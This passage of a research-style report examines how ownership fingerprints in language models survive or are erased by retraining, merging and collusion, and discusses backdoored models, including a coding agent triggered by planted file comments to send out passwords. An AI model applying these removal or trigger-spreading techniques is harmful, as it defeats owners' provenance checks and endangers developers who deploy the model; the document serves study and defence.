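*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of blind removal. It first trained the model on 300 examples to break memorised associations in general, then on 600 ordinary examples to restore its abilities, using four consumer graphics cards.

The method cut the share of keys that worked from 100 percent to 0 with each of instructional fingerprints, undertrained tokens and Chain & Hash, in all three 7-billion-parameter models tested. The share was still 0 after the recovery training.

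They also tested ordinary fine-tuning on one of these models, Llama-2-7B:

| Training | Instructional fingerprints | Undertrained tokens | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary examples | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 6,000 ordinary examples | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| MEraser (300 + 600 examples) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the instructional fingerprints survived retraining on 6,000 ordinary examples, but none survived 900 examples meant to remove them. Survival under ordinary retraining is therefore poor evidence that a fingerprint would withstand an attempt at removal. That includes the high survival rates of other designs, such as the 98.25 percent for fingerprints inserted by knowledge editing. The Chain & Hash result adds little, because 300 ordinary examples had already removed those fingerprints.

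Some fingerprint designers have assumed that secrecy protects their keys from blind removal. *RAFP* (2025) considers an attacker who makes up N prompts and trains the model on new responses to them. If the vocabulary has V tokens and each of the m secret keys is ℓ tokens long, the paper puts the attacker's chance of erasing all the keys at

$$\left(\frac{N}{V^{\ell}}\right)^m$$

By this calculation, even a 1 percent chance would take about 10¹⁰⁵ prompts. But the formula assumes that training on a prompt changes the model's response to that prompt only. The model uses the same weights for different prompts, so a remover can destroy the response to a key by training on other prompts, without guessing the key.

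### How blind was the test?

Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't use the keys or responses, but the researchers had them and could check their progress. A real remover would not have them, and so would not know when to stop. With 100 examples in the first phase, about 40 percent of the instructional fingerprints still worked, and with 200 about 14 percent did, so the researchers settled on 300. They also trained longer and at a higher learning rate against this scheme than against the others.

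*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) retested MEraser and confirmed that it removes 90 to 100 percent of fingerprints. But each scheme needed different training settings, and the paper notes that suitable settings are hard to find when the scheme is unknown. Someone who wants to be sure of removing the fingerprint could train harder than necessary, but this could damage the model more.

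Planting a known item and training until it disappears does not guarantee that any unknown items have gone too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence of this kind on a backdoored retrieval model, which finds documents for an AI search agent. The planted association went from working every time to never working, but the original backdoor remained.

### What removal costs the model

Zhang and colleagues measured the damage partly by perplexity, for which lower is better. Removing instructional fingerprints left it well above its starting value:

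| Model | Before removal | After the first phase | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| AmberChat-7B | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |

The average probability that AmberChat assigned to the token that actually came next fell from about 23 to 11 percent. This average is the geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity.

With the other two schemes, perplexity fell. But the starting model already carried a fingerprint, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that inserting it had made the model worse.

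They also ran Mistral-7B through five benchmark tests before and after removing undertrained-token fingerprints, and its scores fell on all five. The largest drop was from 48.1 to 40.3 percent, on a test in which the model has to judge which of three ways two statements are related. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing. Zhang and colleagues had specified that a successful attacker must keep more than 90 percent of the model's accuracy. On two of the five tests, the model kept only 84 and 89 percent.

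Using 1,000 recovery examples instead of 600 improved three of the four scores the researchers compared, but the score that had already dropped most fell slightly further, to 39.3 percent. The researchers did not report these tests for instructional fingerprints, which took the most training to remove.

A remover may not have to repeat the whole process for every model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on an unmarked base model and merged it into marked versions. This removed the fingerprints completely in most cases, though in one case 37.5 percent of the undertrained-token fingerprints remained. The method requires an unmarked copy of the base model, which a remover may not have.

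### Would it work against thousands of fingerprints?

Nobody seems to have tested whether further training can remove the fingerprints from a model that has thousands of them. The MEraser experiments included Chain & Hash fingerprints with ten keys in each of three models. If the keys were independent and equally durable, a result in which none of the 30 survived would still be compatible with a true survival rate of 9.5 percent. At that rate, about 97 of 1,024 fingerprints would still work.

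Because of crowding, a model with many fingerprints might well lose a larger share of them, but more could still survive than in a model that started with ten.

Nasery and colleagues, whose Perinucleus scheme holds the most fingerprints, used meta-learning to protect them against later fine-tuning, but only on generic data. They reasoned that an adversary who doesn't know the keys couldn't target the fingerprints. MEraser doesn't need the keys, but its training is far more destructive than generic fine-tuning. Testing MEraser on 1,024 or 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints would show whether the protection is enough.

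### When some of the items are known

An owner who uses a fingerprint in a dispute may have to reveal it, and the accused company can then try to remove it by training the model further. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by giving an attacker half of a set of fingerprints. The attacker then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on a mixture of the leaked prompts and ordinary questions.

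Their fingerprints are not strictly embedded items, because the owner doesn't train them into the model. Instead, the owner searches for extra text that, when added to a multiple-choice question, makes the model choose an answer it would otherwise be very unlikely to give. The standard set has 20 such prompts. The owner can add the extra text as one block or spread pieces of it through the question.

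With enough training, none of the leaked prompts produced the secret answer any more. Of the prompts that had not leaked, at least 70 percent still worked under every condition tested when the owner had split the text among four places, and at least 80 percent did when the owner had used eight. Prompts with the text in one block survived less often. For comparison, unrelated models gave the secret answer to an average of 10 to 31 percent of these one-block prompts, depending on which model the owner was protecting.

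The difference between four and eight places is only a single prompt, if ten of the 20 prompts stayed secret. The difference between split and unsplit text is better supported, because Wu and colleagues also measured how far each secret answer led the best alternative. After the attack, the secret answer had lost its lead in 40 percent of cases with unsplit text and in 17 to 18 percent with split text.

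Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, studied fingerprints that the owner trains into the model. They assumed that just one fingerprint pair had become known, and they trained the model to forget it. The success rate of two older designs, including instructional fingerprints, dropped sharply within the first few rounds, while the models' ordinary performance stayed the same. The success rate of their own design stayed at 100 percent.

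In that design, a secret encoder turns an ordinary text into an unreadable input, and the owner trains the model to recover the text. The owner can produce a new key from any suitable text, so the model has to learn a general rule instead of a short list of pairs. Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that an attacker can't reconstruct the encoder from a few disclosed pairs. The proof doesn't rule out blind removal, which works without reconstructing the encoder.

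### Why one leak need not expose the rest

Suppose an attacker trains against a known item A, and the model also holds an unknown item B. Let h_A and h_B be the gradients of the two items' leads. If a small training step lowers A's lead as directly as possible, then for every unit that A loses, B loses about

$$\frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is large if the two items depend on the same weights in the same way, as they may when they share a response. With instructional fingerprints, for example, making "hedgehog" less likely after one key probably makes it less likely after the others.

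For example, suppose both items start with a lead of 3, and the attacker lowers A's lead by 4. If the ratio is 0.8, B's lead falls by 3.2 and B fails too, but if the ratio is 0.05, B's lead falls by only 0.2, to 2.8.

Small effects can add up, however. If 20 items leaked and training against each of them lowered B's lead by 0.2, B would lose 4 in total and fail. Some effects might cancel out, because training against one item can strengthen another. Still, an owner with a large set can't assume that the unknown half is safe just because a single leak did little harm. None of these experiments tested a leak of hundreds of trained-in fingerprints.

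### Merging the model with another

Removal doesn't always require training. *Model merging* combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, usually to get one model with the abilities of both. The simplest method averages the two sets of weights, giving the marked model a share λ and the other model the rest.

Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B and merged it with either the unmarked instruct (chat) version or the unmarked base version:

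| Weight of the marked model (λ) | Survival, merged with instruct version | Survival, merged with base version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Mixing the marked model equally with the instruct version left about 626 fingerprints, and a mix that was one-fifth marked model left about 109.

A fingerprint's lead helps explain why the losses accelerate. If the lead changed in proportion to the weights, the merged model's lead would be the weighted average of the two models' leads. In the earlier example, "Deutsch" is 2.9 behind "German" in the unmarked model. If fingerprint training put it 3 ahead, an equal mix would give it a lead of 0.05, and the fingerprint would barely survive. At λ = 0.2, "Deutsch" would need a lead of more than 11.6 in the marked model to stay ahead. Real networks don't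 behave this simply, but a strongly learned fingerprint should survive with a smaller share of the marked model in the mix.

A low λ also weakens whatever made the marked model worth copying. At λ = 0.2, a company that has copied a specialised medical model keeps only a fifth of the weight changes that made it specialised. Nasery and colleagues therefore consider values of 0.5 and above realistic, and at least 60 percent of their fingerprints survived in that range.

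Results for smaller sets of fingerprints conflict. When Zhang and colleagues merged fingerprinted versions of Llama-2-7B with a mathematics model in roughly equal parts, all the instructional fingerprints disappeared, but more than half of the Chain & Hash fingerprints survived. *DNF* (2026) reports the opposite for Mistral, where an equal mix largely removed the Chain & Hash fingerprints and the instructional ones survived much better. *DNF* attributes the durability of instructional fingerprints to their rare tokens, which have little to do with the model's ordinary behaviour, but the instructional fingerprints that disappeared from Llama-2-7B contain rare tokens too. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, merging at an equal ratio completely removed one scheme's fingerprints from one model, but merging the same model at other ratios failed to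 remove them. Someone who can't test for the fingerprint therefore has little reason to trust that merging has removed it.

Someone who only wants to defeat an ownership check may not need to change the weights. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded most or all checks in each of ten fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

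### Do removed items come back?

A little further training can sometimes bring back an item that had only been suppressed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) showed this for image classifiers. The researchers applied several removal methods, which reduced attack success to very low levels, and then trained the models for five epochs on a few examples containing the trigger, less than 1 percent of the number originally used to plant the backdoor. Attack success quickly rose again after every removal method. Clean models given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the few examples must have revived something that was already there.

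*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. After either of two pruning-based removal methods, 50 malicious examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a method that removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. This suggests that some methods erase more than others. But the comparison included no model that had never had the backdoor, so it doesn't show how much of the return was new learning.

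Research on unlearning provides stronger evidence of suppression, because a model can recover unlearned material without being trained on it again. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Those examples could not have taught the model that knowledge, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

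Whether forgotten material returns depends on the new training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared training on harmless sentences that shared the material's topic with training on harmless sentences that shared its grammatical form. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, many updates on the same-topic sentences restored nothing, but a few updates on the sentences with similar grammar restored the forgotten keywords. The method that suppressed the keywords fastest was also the most vulnerable to their return. Failing to revive an item with one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the item is gone.

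That caution applies to MEraser. The fingerprints did not return during training on the 600 recovery examples, but those examples were only one kind of data, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to bring the fingerprints back. Fingerprints might also behave differently from hazardous knowledge.

A researcher could check whether removal erased the fingerprints or only suppressed them by retraining a supposedly cleaned model on half of the original fingerprints and testing it on the other half. An unmarked model would need the same retraining as a control. If the untrained half appeared only in the cleaned model, the removal had only suppressed it. The test would need fingerprints with unrelated responses, because a model that relearns "hedgehog" for four keys might also give it for the other four.

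## How many survivors are enough?

Whether enough fine-tuned behaviours have survived, or too many, depends on who is asking. An owner can identify a model even if fewer than half of its fingerprints still work. A developer who has downloaded a model with a backdoor may be at risk even if the trigger now works only 2 percent of the time.

### The owner's threshold

An unmarked model will sometimes give a secret response by chance, so the owner has to require more matches than chance could plausibly produce. In the scheme of Nasery and colleagues, the owner picks each response at random from k candidates, usually three, and keeps the choice secret. Whatever an unmarked model answers, it has at most a 1/k chance of matching on each key, so it averages at most M/k matches over M keys.

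Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a count is likely to rise above its average. The probability that an unmarked model reaches m matches is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

for any m above M/k. An owner who accepts a false positive rate of a can set this expression equal to a and solve for m:

$$m = \frac{M}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{M\ln(1/a)}{2}}$$

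The first term is the most that chance should produce on average, and the second is a safety margin. Gloaguen and colleagues' requirement of 401 matches comes from this formula with a = 0.001. That rate may be too high for an owner who checks many services, since it allows about one false accusation for every 1,000 innocent ones. With k = 3 and a rate of one in a million, the owner needs:

| Keys | Matches needed, by the formula | Share of keys | Matches needed, by exact calculation |
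|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | impossible | – | impossible |
| 16 | 16 | 100% | 15 |
| 64 | 43 | 67% | 41 |
| 1,024 | 426 | 42% | 415 |

The last column adds up the exact binomial probabilities. Its requirements are less strict because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the risk. Eight keys are too few even under the exact calculation, because an unmarked model has a (1/3)⁸, or one in 6,561, chance of matching them all.

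The margin grows only with the square root of M, so larger sets need a smaller share of survivors. If a fraction F of the fingerprints survives, the average number of survivors reaches the threshold when

$$M \geq \frac{\ln(1/a)}{2\,(F-1/k)^2}$$

This takes about 37 fingerprints at a survival rate of 77 percent, about 98 at 60 percent, and about 1,555 at 40 percent. At one third or below, no number is enough. An owner should embed more than these minimums, because a model whose expected count is right at the threshold would fail about half the time.

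### What the threshold assumes

The one-in-three chance is a worst case. When Nasery and colleagues checked the responses to 1,024 keys on several unmarked models, most of the models gave most of the responses a probability below 10 percent. If the chance were 10 percent for every key, 187 matches would be enough. An owner could guarantee a 10 percent chance by choosing each response from ten candidates instead of three. The researchers found that this hardly affected the model's benchmark scores. However, the extra candidates are less likely continuations, so the fingerprints would probably be less durable.

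The formula also holds only if the matches are independent, which they are when the owner chooses a response separately and at random for each key. If eight keys share one response, the owner has made only one choice, and a model that happened to give that response to everything would match all eight. Designs with so few keys rely on the response being too odd for any unmarked model to give. That is often a reasonable judgement about other models, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

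Tests on real models give only limited support for such a judgement. Nasery and colleagues compared six fingerprinted models with 14 unmarked ones and found that as few as ten keys separated the two groups well. But even if a test wrongly flagged none of the 14 unmarked models, its true false positive rate could still be 19 percent.

The remaining assumption is that the owner is honest. Someone trying to claim another company's model could collect its answers first and then choose "secret" responses to match. To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic hash of the key and a secret value to choose each response. A dishonest claimant could still try different secret values until enough responses matched. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, a computer could succeed quickly.

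A commitment published before the dispute, like the one Adi and colleagues required, closes that gap. Without one, the threshold has to be much higher. Reducing the chance per attempt to 2⁻¹²⁸, a common standard in cryptography, takes 555 matches out of 1,024. The 790 or so fingerprints that survived fine-tuning on Alpaca would still be enough.

### Each dispute uses up keys

An owner who wins a dispute has usually shown the other side which keys they used. If the owner published the model openly, everyone else who hosts it can then block those keys too. An owner who expects more than one dispute therefore has to save some keys for later ones.

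Suppose 77 percent of 1,024 fingerprints survive and the owner uses 64 new keys for each check. About 49 should match, and the owner needs 43, so each check would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The keys would last for 16 checks, or eight disputes if the owner uses one batch for a quiet first test and another for formal proof in each. An owner with only ten keys could hardly hold any back for later checks.

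The owner can find out which keys still work only by sending them to the suspect service, so they can't save keys by sending only the working ones. In the worst case, each test makes a key public. But an operator may not notice a few ordinary-looking sentences among millions of requests, so wording the keys naturally can make the supply last longer.

Some designs let the owner create new checks as needed. An owner with a French watermark can ask new questions in French, and the secret encoder in *iSeal* can turn any suitable text into a new key. But each owner's checks all depend on one secret, so disclosing it would spoil every later check.

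### When recipients pool their copies

An owner who shares a model privately can put different fingerprints in each recipient's copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Recipients may work together to defeat this by running their copies side by side. If each fingerprint is in only one copy, that copy will answer the fingerprint's key differently from the others. The recipients can then return the answer most copies give, or refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree.

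Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each fingerprint into each copy with probability p, independently of the others. Any K copies then share about Mpᴷ fingerprints. When a query contains the key for one of these shared fingerprints, every copy in the coalition gives the same secret response, so the colluders see no disagreement.

To find the source, the owner sends all M keys. For each secret response that comes back, the owner gives a point to every copy that contains that fingerprint, and names the copy with the most points.

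For example, with 2,048 fingerprints and p = 0.243, each copy contains about 498. If nobody colludes, the true source scores about 498 and any other copy about 121. If three recipients collude and refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, they still respond to the 29 or so keys that all three share, so each of them scores about 29, while an innocent recipient scores about 7. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, detection was nearly perfect once the owner used more than 2,048 fingerprints.

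Colluders can make identification harder by deliberately giving some secret responses that only one of them has. This adds points to innocent copies that happen to contain the same fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues' proof allows for this strategy, and shows that the owner will still identify at least one colluder, with probability 1 − δ, if

$$M = O\!\left(2^K K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta)\right)$$

where N is the number of copies and K is the largest coalition. The O hides a constant factor. With p = 1/(2K), the steps of the proof imply that 4K(2K)ᴷ ln(2N/δ) fingerprints are enough for K of two or more. For 2,048 copies and a 1 percent chance of failure, that gives:

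| Colluders | Fingerprints in total | Fingerprints in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,650 | about 410 |
| 3 | about 33,500 | about 5,600 |
| 4 | about 847,000 | about 106,000 |
| 5 | about 26 million | about 2.6 million |

The researchers put at most 24,576 fingerprints into one model, so an owner could obtain this guarantee against three colluders but not four. In the three-way tests, about 500 fingerprints per copy were enough, which is fewer than the bound requires. Doubling the number of copies raises the required number of fingerprints by only about 5 percent, much less than allowing for a larger coalition does.

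Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because K colluders have to run K models for every question. Colluders could avoid this by averaging their copies' weights into one model. The fingerprints that all the copies share should survive averaging better than the rest, but the proof doesn't cover averaging.

The proof also assumes that every fingerprint still works. If three colluders each fine-tuned their copy first, and each copy independently kept 77 percent of its fingerprints, only 0.77³, or 46 percent, of the shared ones would still work in all three, reducing the 29 shared responses to about 13. The researchers leave combining fine-tuning with collusion to future work.

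### For the downloader, one activation may be enough

Someone who builds on a downloaded model has no use for a threshold of 42 percent. A coding agent needs to send off a file of passwords only once. If a backdoor works on a share p of triggered inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues trained, the backdoor still worked 2 percent of the time with the trigger at the earliest position. At that rate, 35 triggered inputs give a better-than-even chance of at least one activation, and 100 give an 87 percent chance. The attacker can increase the number of triggered inputs by putting the comment in many files, or in one file that many agents will read.

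A behaviour may survive even if it never appears in testing. If 100 triggered inputs produce no activations, the true rate could still be 2.95 percent, and at that rate the next 100 would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one activation. To keep the risk of any activation below 1 percent over 10,000 triggered inputs, the rate would have to be no more than about one in a million. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million triggered tests with no activations, and the developer would need to know the trigger to run them.

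But the inputs may not be independent. A 2 percent average could mean that every input has a 2 percent chance of working, or that 2 percent of inputs always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who tries 100 different inputs at random still has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but one who repeats a single input 100 times has only a 2 percent chance. Repeating an input also rarely helps under greedy decoding, because the model normally gives the same answer each time.

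The backdoor's success rate may also differ between deployments. Suppose it works 20 percent of the time at one company in ten, because of how that company's agents receive their files, and never works at the other nine. The average is again 2 percent, but 100 triggered inputs at a randomly chosen company have only about a 10 percent chance of activating the backdoor at least once. An attacker who can reach many companies would still succeed at about a tenth of them.

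The same agent obeyed 20 percent of the time when the trigger was at a random position, and the gap between the two positions shows that context matters. Dependence doesn't always help the defender, because an attacker who learns which contexts work best can concentrate on them and succeed much more often than average.

### Retraining that fails both

Suppose a model contains 1,024 fingerprints from its legitimate owner and a backdoor from someone who tampered with it later. After a developer fine-tunes the model, 30 percent of the fingerprints still work and the backdoor works on 2 percent of triggered inputs. The owner has 307 matches and needs 426, so the ownership check fails. The backdoor is still likely to activate at least once in 100 triggered inputs.

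The owner can prepare for such losses by embedding more items, and knows which prompts to send afterwards. The developer, however, can't choose how firmly the attacker planted the backdoor and may not know it exists.

Their interests can also conflict. A developer who worries about hidden triggers may retrain a downloaded model to break memorised associations, and this can destroy a legitimate owner's evidence of ownership. A procedure that protects an owner's fingerprints from later training could also protect an attacker's backdoor.

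### What identified models in real disputes

Three public cases show what people have used to establish where a model came from. Planted fingerprints seem to have played no part in two of them. In the third, the model carried a mark, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

**Llama3-V.** In 2024, a team including two Stanford undergraduates released this image-and-text model. Developers soon noticed that it was very similar to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the structure and code were nearly identical apart from some renamed variables. Llama3-V also had the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols the Chinese team had newly defined.

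As further evidence, both models could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts that the MiniCPM team had spent months scanning and annotating. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua says in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that the team had never published this data and that the two models made the same mistakes. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that the students conceded their architecture was "very similar". Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) dates their public apology to 3 June.

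*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes this as a case of fingerprinting through a model's answers. That describes the method fairly, but the Chinese team had taught its model to read the slips because the skill was useful. The skill worked like a fingerprint by accident, because the training data was private. The shared mistakes were especially strong evidence, since two teams working separately could both learn to read the characters but would be unlikely to misread the same ones in the same way.

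**Miqu.** In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People suspected it came from the French company Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format and did very well on benchmarks. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. A quantised model stores its weights at lower precision.

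This is the only one of the three cases with a known deliberate mark. The setting resembles the one collusion-resistant fingerprints are meant for, in which a company gives early copies to a few customers. Mistral may have used the mark to trace the leak, but Mensch's statement doesn't explain what kind of watermark it was or how he knew where the copy came from. The public clues were the prompt format and the benchmark scores, followed by Mensch's confirmation.

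When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer routed traffic from Cursor's software through a program on his own computer and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor confirmed the connection within hours and called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership, so the dispute was about disclosure rather than theft.

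Outsiders identified the model from one careless label, without testing the model itself. If Cursor had renamed the model, they would have needed other evidence, such as a fingerprint that had survived a great deal of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, and reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. A Cursor executive estimated that the company's own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing used to make Composer 2. The fingerprint experiments used far less fine-tuning, so their survival rates may not apply to Composer 2.

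Cursor was also in the downloader's position. Its agent can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, the abilities an inherited backdoor like the "TEST MODE" one would need. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but the concern has reached the US Congress. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a joint investigation by two House committees used Cursor's owner, Anysphere, as one of its three main examples. The resulting report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how those models behave.
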